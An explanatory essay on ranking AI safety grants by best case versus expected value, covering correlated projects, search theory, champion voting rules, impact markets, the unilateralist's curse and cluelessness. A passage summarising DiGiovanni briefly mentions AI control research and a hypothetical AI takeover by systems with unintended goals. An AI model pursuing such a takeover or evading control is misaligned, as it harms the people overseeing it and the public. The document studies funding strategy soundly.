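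### When one success is enough

A funder who needs only one success should avoid projects that would all fail together. Ten independent projects with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the ten are so closely related that they succeed or fail together, the chance is only 5%.

Most real portfolios fall somewhere between projects that succeed independently and projects that all succeed or fail together. Suppose all ten projects rely on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and if it is true, each has an independent 10% chance of success. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, and the chance of at least one success is 33%. If the assumption instead has a 10% chance of being true and each project would then have a 50% chance, each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 10%.

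Variety can be worth more than a higher best case. Ten versions of one idea that succeed or fail together, with a 5% chance of solving a problem worth 1,000, have a combined expected value of 50. Ten unrelated ideas, each with a 5% chance of solving a problem worth only 300, have a combined expected value of about 120.

A funder who can wait for one result before paying for the next project has a further reason to look at the upside. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best order for someone who investigates options one at a time and uses only the best one found. In his example, a research department can develop either or both of two processes for making the same product. The alpha process costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240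 and otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega only 19.7. Even so, the department should start with omega, because a success makes it unnecessary to pay for alpha and a failure still leaves alpha available. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, which is less than 1% more than the 55.9 from starting with alpha.

The general rule gives each option a reservation price, which is the guaranteed reward at which the searcher would be indifferent between taking it and paying to investigate the option as well. The searcher investigates the option with the highest reservation price first, and stops once the best reward found is higher than every remaining price. Outcomes below an option's reservation price don't affect that price, so the order depends only on costs, delays and the upper part of each option's reward distribution.

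If an option costs c, gives its result at once, and pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, its reservation price is R − c/p. When every option offers the same prize, the searcher should therefore start with the one that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost. This is a problem for anyone who defends best-case ranking by saying that alignment needs only one solution. All the projects that might find that solution would have the same best case, so the ranking could not tell them apart.

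Weitzman lists several things that the model leaves out, including correlated options, parallel searches and a binding deadline. If AI progress sets a deadline, a funder cannot wait for each result and has to pay for several projects at once. The model also assumes that a searcher can ignore a bad result. In a footnote, Weitzman suggests how to include the risk that investigating an option causes an accident, ending the search and wiping out all rewards. If results arrive without delay, an option that costs 10 and has a 10% chance of paying 1,000 has a reservation price of 900. A 5% risk of such an accident cuts that price to 586.

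### Whether alignment needs only one success

The best argument for ranking projects by their best case is that a safety method is knowledge. If one group found a reliable way to make AI systems do what people intend, others could easily copy it, and a second method for the same job would add little.

But there may be no single method reliable enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that every alignment technique has failure modes, conditions in which it has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. People who work on AI safety increasingly favour defence in depth, using several protections so that some can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai examine how far seven techniques share seven failure modes, because techniques that all fail in the same conditions protect no better than one.

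Under defence in depth, later successes can be worth more than the first. Suppose each protection misses one dangerous action in ten, independently of the others, and an AI system attempts 100 such actions, any one of which would be a disaster if it got through. With one protection, disaster is practically certain. With two, the probability is 63%, and with three, about 10%. If the three protections all miss the same actions, disaster is again practically certain.

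Developers also have to use a method once it exists. If a method has a 50% chance of being ready in time and a 10% chance of being adopted by everyone who needs it, the chance of both is 5%. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of readiness raises this to 6%, while adding them to the chance of adoption raises it to 10%. A funder should therefore look for the weakest step, which may not be the one with the most impressive best case.

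The idea that one success is enough therefore fits particular technical questions better than it fits AI safety as a whole. Variety is valuable either way, since rival solutions and layered protections are both worth less if they fail together.

A funder may then face several separate problems, each needing one good answer. In a simple model of hits-based giving, only the most successful grant in each area counts, and the values of grants within an area follow an exponential distribution, which has a fairly light tail. If the average grant in an area is worth v, the nth grant there raises the expected value of the best one by v/n. The funder does best when the last grant in each area adds the same amount, so the number of grants in each area should be proportional to v. With averages of 1, 2 and 3 and money for 84 grants, the areas get 14, 28 and 42. If the values of all grants added up instead,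 all 84 should go to the third area.

A funder who cares only about hits should still spread the money across areas, but less evenly as the tails get heavier. If values follow a Pareto distribution with the same index a in every area, the number of grants in each should be roughly proportional to v^(a/(a − 1)). At an index of 2 this is v², and the 84 grants divide into 6, 24 and 54.

### The right to stop

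Funding a project in stages makes uncertain projects more attractive, because the funder can abandon those that start badly. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 5% chance of producing a benefit worth 1,500 in the same units. Its expected benefit is 75, less than its cost, so it is not worth funding.

Now suppose a pilot costing 10 of the 100 gives a promising result for 20% of projects, including every project that would eventually succeed. After a promising pilot, the chance of success is 25%, and continuing is worth 0.25 × 1,500 − 90 = 285. The whole plan is worth 0.2 × 285 − 10 = 47. The expected benefit is still 75, but expected spending drops from 100 to 28, so the best case needed to break even drops from 2,000 to 560.

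The pilot does not have to be this accurate. If it gives a promising result for 60% of the projects that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail, the plan is still worth about 15. If the pilot provides no information, the funder should turn the project down as before. A project certain to return 110 for a cost of 100 gains nothing from a pilot, because its return is already known.

Coefficient Giving describes a grant programme that developed in this way. Earlier efforts at housing reform had repeatedly failed when it became the first major funder of the YIMBY ("Yes In My Backyard") movement, which campaigns for rules that allow more housing. Coefficient Giving increased its support once the early activists proved unexpectedly credible and influential.

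Some AI safety funding has a similar structure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants to be paid by the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. About $6 million of this had already gone out as Speculation Grants, which are awarded before the evaluators finish their work. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance received $30,000 early, and the evaluators then recommended a total of $400,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had been awarded $235,000 early, but the evaluators recommended only $85,000. The months between the two decisions let evaluators look more closely, but research seldom produces results in that time.

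Funding a project in stages works only if early signs are informative and the funder actually stops when they are bad. An alignment agenda may look much the same after a year whether or not it will succeed. Stopping saves only the money not yet spent, and it doesn't undo the publication of a dangerous result.

### Letting one enthusiast decide

Venture capital firms often let a single partner approve an early investment. In *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) surveyed 55 of the largest American firms, of which 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% of the firms let one partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless someone used a veto. This is a champion rule, under which one enthusiastic evaluator is enough. At the next stage, the share that let one partner decide outright fell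 to 20%, and for mature startups the firms mostly wanted a majority or everyone to agree. The firms said they use the champion rule to catch outliers, according to *Catching outliers*, the version of the paper that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024.

This looks odd at first, because a majority vote uses more people's information. Malenko and colleagues built a model to explain it. A project's value is the sum of several features, such as its team, technology and market:

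V = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M

The features are independent, follow the same distribution, have a mean of zero and can't fall below a fixed limit. Each of N partners sees one feature perfectly and knows nothing about the other features. All partners want to maximise V minus the cost of investing. The firm invests if at least k partners vote yes, where k = 1 is a champion rule and k = N is unanimity.

Partners adjust their votes to the voting rule. Under a champion rule, a partner's yes changes the result only if everybody else has voted no. A sensible partner treats those no votes as evidence against the proposal and votes yes only if it has an exceptional feature. Under unanimity, a partner's vote matters only if everybody else has voted yes, so each partner can be more lenient.

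The best rule depends on whether outstanding projects tend to be good on every feature or extraordinary on one. Suppose a project's scores on two independent features each follow a standard normal distribution and add up to 6. The scores are about 8,000 times as likely to be 3 and 3 as 6 and 0. If they instead follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an index of 1.7, and add up to 100, they are about 6,000 times as likely to be 99 and 1 as 50 and 50. With heavy tails, an outstanding project usually has one extraordinary feature and several ordinary ones. Only one partner will see anything special in it, so a majority vote may reject it.

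Malenko and colleagues prove that, when features are heavy-tailed, the champion rule is the most likely to accept a project of extremely high value. It also has the highest expected value of any voting rule if a large enough share of the total value comes from such projects. But it misses projects that are fairly good in every respect, and it loses its advantage in finding outstanding projects when the tails are light.

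Their numerical example has five partners, 20 features and a tail index of 1.7. Half of all projects fail regardless of their features, and the champion rule accepts 1% of proposals.

| Voting rule | Chance that one investment returns at least ten times its cost | Chance of at least one such return in 25 investments |
|---|---|---|
| Champion (one of five) | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| Majority (three of five) | 0.9% | 20.2% |
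| Unanimity (five of five) | 0.65% | 15% |

Malenko and colleagues note that assuming independent features exaggerates the gap. For grants, the assumption that partners see their features perfectly probably matters more. If evaluators make errors, the champion may be the person who overestimates the project most, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Under this rule, the other evaluators can't correct that error by expressing doubts.

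The model also only partly supports Open Philanthropy's 2016 advice to minimise the number of people making decisions. Open Philanthropy argued that compromises among many people are unlikely to have an extraordinary upside. In the numerical example, however, one person deciding alone would see the decisive feature of an outstanding project only one time in 20, while at least one of five people would see it five times in 20. The advantage comes from having many independent judges who can each approve a project alone.

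The model's assumption that losses are limited is especially doubtful when a project can do harm. It holds for an investor but not always for a grantmaker. In an appendix, Malenko and colleagues reverse the model so that features have a limited upside and a heavy lower tail. A disastrous project then usually has one terrible feature that only one partner can see, so only a rule requiring unanimous approval is certain to reject it. If both tails are heavy, the champion rule finds the outstanding projects but also funds disastrous ones.

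The other condition is that evaluators want the same thing. Malenko and colleagues show that the champion rule stops being optimal if partners care too much about the feature each of them sees, because they then push through weak projects. An AI safety evaluator who cares about technical progress but gives little weight to the risk of speeding up dangerous AI could do the same, and people outside the fund would bear the harm.

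A champion rule with a veto might account for both the best and worst cases, since one person can approve a project for its great strength and another can block it for a terrible flaw. For seed deals, 30% of the surveyed firms had such a rule, though the investors seem to use the veto rarely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a champion-like process without a binding veto. It generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund, and evaluators who object can publicly disendorse a recommendation. Two or more did so for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, which still received a recommendation of $667,000.

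## Projects that may do harm: how ignoring losses changes the ranking

The arguments for ranking projects by their best case mostly assume that a failed project costs only the money spent on it. But AI safety projects can also do harm, and a funder who looks only at gains counts every harmful outcome as zero.

### Why wider uncertainty looks better

Suppose a funder multiplies each good outcome by its probability and counts every harmful outcome as zero. Each project in the table has two equally likely outcomes.

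| Outcomes | Expected value | Score if losses count as zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or −15 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 45 or −55 | −5 | 22.5 |
| 95 or −105 | −5 | 47.5 |
| 10 or 0 | 5 | 5 |

The first three projects do the same harm on average, but the score rises as their outcomes spread out. Raising the good outcome by 10 and lowering the bad one by 10 leaves the expected value unchanged but adds 5 to the score. Only the project in the last row is worth funding, yet it ranks third both by this score and by best case. Better estimates would not correct the ranking, even if the funder knew every probability exactly.

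Ignoring losses is correct for the holder of a financial option. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the market price ends up higher, the holder gains the difference. If it ends up lower, the holder lets the option lapse and loses only the price paid for the option. Bigger swings in the share price therefore make the option more valuable. A funder can similarly abandon a harmful project, but the people it harms cannot avoid the losses.

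### Investors who share in the good but not the harm

An impact market would give investors in charitable projects this kind of payoff. A project's founders sell shares in it to pay for the work. If the project succeeds, a philanthropist buys the shares from the investors at a price that reflects the good it did. Alexander explains in *Impact Markets* (2022) that philanthropists might like this because they would only have to recognise which projects had worked, while investors risked their own money predicting which ones would.

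In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) object that shares in a project that did terrible damage are worth nothing, the same as shares in a project that had no effect. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of success, and a philanthropist would pay $1 million for its shares if it succeeded. The shares are worth $100,000 today, whether failure would be harmless or catastrophic. Every investor could believe that the project will do more harm than good and still want to buy shares.

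Alexander gives an example in which a $1 million project would cure malaria in Senegal, a benefit worth $5 million, but has a 25% chance of side effects that cost $100 million. The expected cost of the side effects is $25 million, so on average the project does $20 million more harm than good, before counting the $1 million spent on it. But an investor who puts in $1 million has a 75% chance of selling the shares for $5 million, so the expected payout is $3.75 million no matter how bad the side effects would be.

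Harmful projects can also get conventional funding, but only if at least one funder thinks the project is good on balance, whereas an impact market can fund a project even if nobody thinks so. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about work on catastrophic risks from technology, where a project might draw attention to dangerous information or intensify competition between AI companies.

Denis Drescher and two colleagues, who were building an impact market, defended the idea in the post's comments. They expected investors to find good projects that large funders would never hear about, and pointed out that prize contests have long rewarded results without routinely causing catastrophes. Another commenter noted that ordinary startup investors also have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested, even if the startup does great harm. Someone replied that startups usually grow if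 they are useful and stop if they aren't, and that people they harm can sue. These checks are much weaker when a single publication or experiment can have lasting effects.

Another comment suggests comparing what the same money would fund with and without an impact market. If philanthropists pledge $10 million to buy shares in five years, some projects get funding because they might turn out very well, while others that a funder would have judged good in advance lose it. The commenter tentatively thinks this exchange does harm, because every careful funder has passed over the projects that only an impact market would fund. That may be too pessimistic about projects that funders never found, but the market provides no way to distinguish them from projects that funders rejected as dangerous.

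Nobody pays grantmakers for their successes in this way, and most care about harm. But a grantmaker who ranks projects by their best case, or who weights gains by probability and leaves out losses, makes the same calculation as these investors.

### Trying to make investors pay for harm

Drescher's main proposal was for philanthropists to pay no more than a project's ex ante value, meaning its expected value given what people knew before it began. A dangerous project that happened to succeed would then earn nothing, so investors would have no reason to back it.

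Hindsight bias makes it difficult for philanthropists to judge a past risk without being swayed by the result. Take a project with a 10% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 90% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Its expected value beforehand is −$800,000. If it succeeds, and a philanthropist later thinks that success had always been 60% likely, they will estimate that value as +$200,000.

The price of the shares also depends on the most generous buyer who might appear. Careful philanthropists who refuse to buy cannot stop someone else from buying. If there is a 20% chance that a careless buyer would pay $1 million after a success, shares in a project with a 10% chance of success are worth $20,000 to an investor today. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt add that founders could start a safe project and later expand it into something riskier. Drescher replied that the shares would cover only the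 project the founders described, and that the market suited finished works such as articles better than organisations whose plans could change.

Another proposal would require every participant to put down a deposit, which a philanthropist could destroy if the project did harm. With a 10% chance of a $1 million payout and a 90% chance of harm, investors would expect a loss once the deposit exceeded about $111,000. The deposit would have to be much larger for rare disasters, exceeding $10 million if the project had the same 10% chance of a payout, an 89% chance of doing nothing and a 1% chance of catastrophe. Few people could pay that, and losing a deposit wouldn't deter someone who expects to die in the catastrophe.

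Large deposits would also discourage good projects that carry some risk. Someone would have to estimate the possible harm in advance to set each deposit, and the market was supposed to leave that kind of forecasting to investors. One commenter worried that a rival exchange could attract investors by asking for no deposit. Another answered that charities and altruistic buyers would not follow those investors there.

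Insurance would leave the forecasting to companies with money at stake. Founders would have to insure against the full cost of any harm, which a trusted board would judge afterwards. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of saving one life and a 50% chance of killing two people. A founder who buys insurance after the project has succeeded pays nothing for the earlier risk. The insurance therefore has to start before the project does, but few people who start charitable projects expect to sell shares in them later. Insurers also have limited assets, so they could not pay for a large enough disaster.

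Critics of a project can't use short selling to make its share price reflect harm to other people. Short selling means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, ideally for less. It can correct a price that overstates the chance of a payout, but the shares in the original example are worth $100,000 to an investor. A critic who sells them short for $60,000 keeps that money 90% of the time but loses $940,000 the other 10%, an average loss of $40,000.

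A market's operators could refuse to list dangerous projects, and Drescher's team said it was ready to do so. Alexander notes that the operators would then need to be good at judging projects in advance. A conventional grantmaker needs the same skill but can use it more directly, by giving harmful outcomes a negative value before paying for anything, as ARM Fund's scale from −5 to +5 allows.

### The most optimistic funder decides

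A field can end up with too many harmful projects even if every funder counts harm correctly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. These people all want the common good and their estimates have no systematic bias, but the action still happens too often because only one person has to overestimate its value and go ahead.

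Suppose a project has a true value V, and each of N funders makes a separate estimate equal to V plus a random error. A funder approves the project if the estimate is above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is smaller than x. Each funder rejects the project with probability F(−V), so the chance that at least one approves it is

1 − F(−V)^N

The table gives this chance for two harmful projects when the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one.

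| Number of funders | Project with true value −1 | Project with true value −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |

A single funder would usually turn down the first project, but ten funders acting separately would probably let it through. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and pay too much. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the same comparison. When several funders act separately, the highest of their estimates of one project decides whether it happens, whereas in the optimizer's curse one funder picks the highest of many estimates of different projects.

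Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

One remedy is for funders to share what they know before deciding, which would help when one funder turned a project down because of a danger the others had missed. Another is for each funder to set a higher threshold for a project's estimated value. If true values average zero and vary as much as the errors in funders' estimates, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two funders and 1 for four, compared with zero for someone deciding alone. A funder can apply such a threshold without talking to the others, but has to guess how many of them might fund the project.

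Funders could also agree to follow a majority vote. With five funders, this cuts the chance of approving the project with a true value of −1 from 58% to 3%. In this model, a project with a true value of +1 would still pass 97% of the time. A majority vote could reject more good projects if the best ones have one extraordinary strength that only one evaluator can see, which is the argument for a champion rule. Giving every funder a veto would reverse the curse, because the most pessimistic funder would then decide.

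The table assumes that funders make independent errors. If all five relied on the same expert and made the same mistake, the chance of approval would stay at 16%. AI safety funders often know one another and consult the same people, so the true figure is probably between 16% and the table's figure for five funders. Funders who rely on the same expert would also be slower to notice a good project that the expert had dismissed.

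Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that many people who defied the majority did a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that the historical record favours acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse moved them closer to the right amount of it. Neither answer shows that unilateral action did more harm than good in the past. But for a funder, the danger is greatest when a project is hard to reverse and several well-informed people have already turned it down because of the harm it might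 do.

### How sure of the sign a funder has to be

Suppose a project will do either good or harm, both of size M, and the chance of good is p. Its expected value is

pM − (1 − p)M = (2p − 1)M

If a project has probability p = 0.51 of doing 1,000 units of good and otherwise does 1,000 units of harm, its expected value is 20 units, only 2% of its best case. A project that is certain to do 20 units of good is worth just as much.

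| Chance of good, p | Expected value as a share of the best case |
|---|---|
| 0.49 | −2% |
| 0.51 | 2% |
| 0.55 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 80% |

Near p = 0.5, small changes in p matter far more than large differences in ambition. A rise from 0.51 to 0.55 makes a project five times as valuable, while a fall to 0.49 makes it harmful in expectation. If a funder's best estimate is 0.51 but could be wrong by 0.05 either way, the expected value ranges from −8% to 12% of the best case. Doubling M doubles both ends of that range, so the funder still can't tell whether the project is worth funding.

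Most projects will probably have no large effect at all. If a project has only a 1% chance of mattering, its expected value is 1% of the figure in the table, but the sign still depends on whether p is above one half. When the possible good and harm differ in size, with a gain of G and a loss of H, a project is worth more than nothing only if

p > H / (G + H)

If the harm would be twice as large as the good, p has to be above two thirds.

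Evidence about the sign of a project's effect can therefore be worth much more than the project itself. At p = 0.51, a funder who goes ahead immediately expects 0.02M. A funder who could first find out whether the project would do good or harm, and fund it only in the first case, expects 0.51M. Real investigations reveal much less than this, but the gap is large enough that it can make sense to pay for an independent review before funding a project with a very large best case. A pilot can also provide this evidence, but it helps only if it can detect harm before the harm is done.

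### When nobody can say what p is

The formula is of limited use to a funder who cannot say whether p is above or below one half. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes simple and complex cases of uncertainty about an action's consequences. In simple cases, a person has no reason to expect good rather than harm. For example, leaving the house a minute later might cause a car accident or prevent one. Greaves argues that it is reasonable to treat such possibilities as equally likely, so they cancel out. In complex cases, there are reasons to expect each outcome but no clear way to weigh them. Safety research might prevent a disaster, or it might reassure an AI company enough to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

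In *Cluelessness* (2026), the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni concludes from complex cases that nobody can justify preferring any action to another by its total effect on the world. DiGiovanni argues that such a preference requires some grounds for expecting that an ideal reasoner, who had the same evidence and considered every possible consequence, would calculate a higher expected value for the preferred action. Someone whose picture of those consequences is too coarse has no such grounds, and DiGiovanni thinks everyone's picture of the very long-term future is that coarse.

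In *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about how AI safety work can backfire, DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can say whether a project to reduce AI risk is positive or negative in expectation without "making an arbitrary call". If a funder has no good reason to rule out any value of p between 0.45 and 0.60, the expected value ranges from −10% to 20% of M. Taking the midpoint gives 5%, but DiGiovanni considers that choice arbitrary too, and counts one option as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every set of probabilities that the evidence allows.

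In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) applies this to AI control, which is research on preventing harm from AI systems even if they have goals that people did not intend. The table shows how this research might change the probability of each of the four long-term futures in DiGiovanni's example, and gives two possible values for a future shaped by benevolent humans.

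| Future | Change in probability | Value, first version | Value, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with unintended goals take over | −2.0 percentage points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans shape the future | +1.0 points | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans shape the future | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

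The research makes an AI takeover less likely in both versions, but it is good overall only if a future shaped by benevolent humans is worth more than 1.42. DiGiovanni considers anything from 0.2 to 2 plausible. In other versions of the example, the research's overall value changes sign because it accidentally makes a takeover more likely, or because it affects the chance of another catastrophe, such as a war between great powers.

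DiGiovanni says that the numbers are wild guesses and that this is the point, since there is no basis for choosing more precise ones. The example shows that reducing the chance of a bad event is not automatically good, but it does not show that the ranges have to be this wide. A funder who accepts the table's changes in probability and its other values, and is confident that a future shaped by benevolent humans is worth more than 1.42, would conclude that the research is good overall. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, say that no reasonable range of probabilities would make efforts to reduce AI risk almost worthless. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such efforts could backfire.

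Other critics defend acting on a best guess even when the range is wide, because a funder has to do something with the money, and keeping it is also a choice. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose is no reason to think either option is better. Lewis, a critic DiGiovanni cites, argues that people who forecast difficult political events do better than chance, and that similar thinking should do slightly better than chance at identifying which actions do good.

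Under the sign formula, even a small advantage would matter. If a funder's guesses about the sign were right 51% of the time, following them would be worth 2% of M on average. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has checked such guesses against long-term results, so they could just as well be right 49% of the time. Success at forecasting elections is only weak evidence of skill at predicting events that nobody has seen before.

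Some critics suggest that the consequences nobody has thought of should cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether these consequences are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they cancel out. Discovering one new danger, for example, should change a person's view of what other dangers might exist. A commenter called this good news, because a funder who learns that their estimates lean one way can correct them. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence is mixed on which way to correct and does not show by how much.

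A related reply is that people make everyday decisions well without imagining every consequence. DiGiovanni agrees, but says long-term effects are different because comparing them requires filling in missing details arbitrarily. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where a person should stop trusting a best guess and start suspending judgement. This is a serious problem for funders because most AI safety grants have effects on both sides of any such line. For example, a grant may produce a usable safety test within a year and also influence how governments treat AI decades later.

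Funders may be able to favour actions that look good under many assumptions, such as doing more research, saving money for later or keeping options open. DiGiovanni accepts that anyone who finds these actions justified should choose them over more speculative projects, but doubts that they avoid the problem. Research can speed up dangerous work, and an option may pass to someone who uses it badly. Holden Karnofsky makes the same point about policy in a remark collected in *Quotes*, where he says that giving a government the power to act is not neutral because nobody knows who will be in office when it uses that power.

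*The Learning Trap* uses a computer simulation to defend action in another way. In the simulation, agents that act on their best guesses learn more than agents that decline to compare their options, so some of the ignorance comes from not acting. How far this applies to AI safety depends on whether funders can observe the effects that matter. They can learn within a few years whether a training programme produces capable researchers, but they may never learn whether those researchers made a catastrophe less likely.

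On DiGiovanni's view, suspending judgement is no reason to do nothing, because nobody can show that doing nothing has better consequences either. DiGiovanni suggests that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. Someone who sets aside the effects they cannot judge may have reason to favour causes with nearer and clearer benefits.

The first-place essay in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) argues that even someone who accepts DiGiovanni's premises can rule out some options. Suppose one project saves 100 lives if some claim is true, another saves 100 lives if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Someone who has no idea whether the claim is true cannot say that either of the first two is better than the third. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two saves 50 lives in expectation, whatever the probability that the claim is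 true, so the third project is a poor choice.

Funders can sometimes offset possible harm by combining projects that would do harm in opposite circumstances. Suppose one project does 100 units of good if AI progress is fast and 50 units of harm if it is slow, while another does 50 units of harm if progress is fast and 100 units of good if it is slow. A funder who cannot estimate the speed of progress cannot tell whether either project is worth funding alone, but funding both does a net 50 units of good in either case. If the possible harm were also 100 units, the pair would do no net good, even though each project had a best case of 100.

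## Five ranking rules applied to the same six projects

A small example shows how much long odds, harmful outcomes and inflated estimates each hurt a funder who ranks projects by best case, and which remedies help. Suppose a funder has money for three of six equally priced projects. The figures are hypothetical. Any probability not shown is the chance that a project changes nothing, and the projects' benefits add up.

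| Project | Possible outcomes | Expected gain, ignoring harm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 80% chance of 10 | 8 | 8 |
| P2 | 50% chance of 30 | 15 | 15 |
| P3 | 10% chance of 200 | 20 | 20 |
| P4 | 2% chance of 1,000, 1% chance of −500 | 20 | 15 |
| P5 | 2% chance of 2,000, 4% chance of −1,500 | 40 | −20 |
| P6 | 0.1% chance of 5,000 | 5 | 5 |

The funder could rank the projects by best case, or by expected gain with harm counted as zero. It could also apply a worst-case screen, rejecting any project whose plausible worst outcome is worse than a set limit, here −1,000, and then ranking the rest by best case. This is a strict version of what Coefficient Giving does when it considers best and worst cases. Or the funder could rank the projects by expected value, using the probabilities in the proposals.

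Those probabilities may be too high, especially for P4, P5 and P6, which depend on rare successes. A more sceptical funder might look at base rates, divide the probabilities for these three projects by three, and then rank by expected value. The table shows what the three projects chosen under each rule are worth if the stated probabilities are right, and if the true probabilities for P4, P5 and P6 are only a third as high.

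| Ranking rule | Projects chosen | Total if stated chances are right | Total if P4, P5 and P6 are a third as likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | P6, P5, P4 | 0 | −43.3 |
| Expected gain, ignoring harm | P5, P3, P4 | 15 | −25 |
| Best case after worst-case screen | P6, P4, P3 | 40 | 23.3 |
| Expected value as stated | P3, P2, P4 | 50 | 36.7 |
| Expected value after correction | P3, P2, P1 | 43 | 43 |

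### Where the losses come from

Ranking by best case selects P4, P5 and P6, which together have an expected value of zero because the expected harm from P5 cancels the expected good from P4 and P6. The three projects have about a 4% chance of producing at least one gain of 1,000 or more, and about a 5% chance of doing harm. The funder leaves out P3, which has the highest expected value, because its best case is only the fourth largest.

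Weighting gains by their probability replaces P6 with P3, which adds 15 units. But it also moves P5 from second place, its rank by best case, to first, with twice the score of any other project.

The worst-case screen removes P5 and lets in P3, which raises the total by 40 of the 50 units that separate best-case ranking from expected value. The other 10 are lost because the screen excludes projects for their potential harm but not for a low chance of success, so the funder still picks P6 over P2.

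### When the stated chances are too high

If P4, P5 and P6 are a third as likely to succeed as stated, their expected values fall to 1.7, −46.7 and 1.7. P5 loses the most because its chance of success shrinks while its chance of harm stays the same. The funder who ranks by best case holds all three projects and loses 43.3 units compared with the stated figures, while the one who ranks by stated expected value holds only P4 and loses 13.3.

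The two expected-value rules differ only in whether the third grant goes to P4 or P1. Correcting the stated chances loses 7 units if they were right and gains 6.3 if they were three times too high. If these are the only two possibilities, the correction is worthwhile when the funder thinks the stated chances are more than 52.5% likely to be too high.

A smaller error would also make P1 the better choice. P4 is worth less than P1 if its chance of success is below 1.3% instead of the stated 2%. Errors of that size are common even where the evidence is much better. For example, in GiveWell's simplified model of a campaign to distribute malaria nets in Uganda, the best guess was that the campaign did 18 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, but the 25th percentile was 7 times.

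Overstating every project's chance of success by the same factor would also change the ranking. If all six projects were a third as likely to succeed as estimated, P1 would be worth 2.7 and P4 1.7. P4 would drop below P1 because its expected harm of 5 units would not shrink with its expected gain.

The funder might do better to investigate P4 than to argue about the correction. If the stated chances are equally likely to be right or three times too high, choosing P4 gives an expected total of 43.3 and choosing P1 gives 43. Learning which is true before choosing would raise the expected total to 46.5. *The Funder's Meta-Problem* (Naguib, 2023) simulates a charity funder who can fund one of ten programmes and re-evaluate one at each step. Re-evaluating the programme that currently looked second best, and updating beliefs by Bayesian methods, produced over 20% more accumulated welfare than never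 re-evaluating after four steps, and over 30% more after seven.

### How fragile the ranking is

P4's place among the best three depends on its 1% chance of harm. If that chance were above 2.4%, P1 would be better, and at 4% P4 would only break even. If P4 were only a third as likely to succeed as stated, it would break even at a 1.3% chance of harm. A funder therefore needs to estimate the chance of a rare disaster to within a percentage point or two.

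The screen's result depends on where the funder sets the limit. At −2,000 it would reject nothing and the total would be zero again. At −400 it would reject P4 as well as P5, and the funder would pick P6, P3 and P2. These are also worth 40 on the stated chances, but if those chances are too high, the total would be 36.7 instead of 23.3.

A screen also ignores how likely the worst outcome is. If P5's chance of doing 1,500 units of harm were 0.1% instead of 4%, it would be worth 38.5 and would be the best project on the list, but a screen at −1,000 would still reject it. The same screen would accept a version of P4 with a 10% chance of −500, even though that version would be worth −30.

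Six invented projects are enough to prove that sensible-sounding rules can lead to different choices, and to show which feature of a project causes the difference. But much of the result depends on how often real proposals resemble P5, which invented projects cannot show. If P5 could do no harm, the three projects with the largest best cases would be worth 60, against 75 for the three with the highest expected values. Best-case ranking would then lose a fifth of the available value instead of all of it. The factor of three is also an assumption, and a real correction needs evidence from similar projects.

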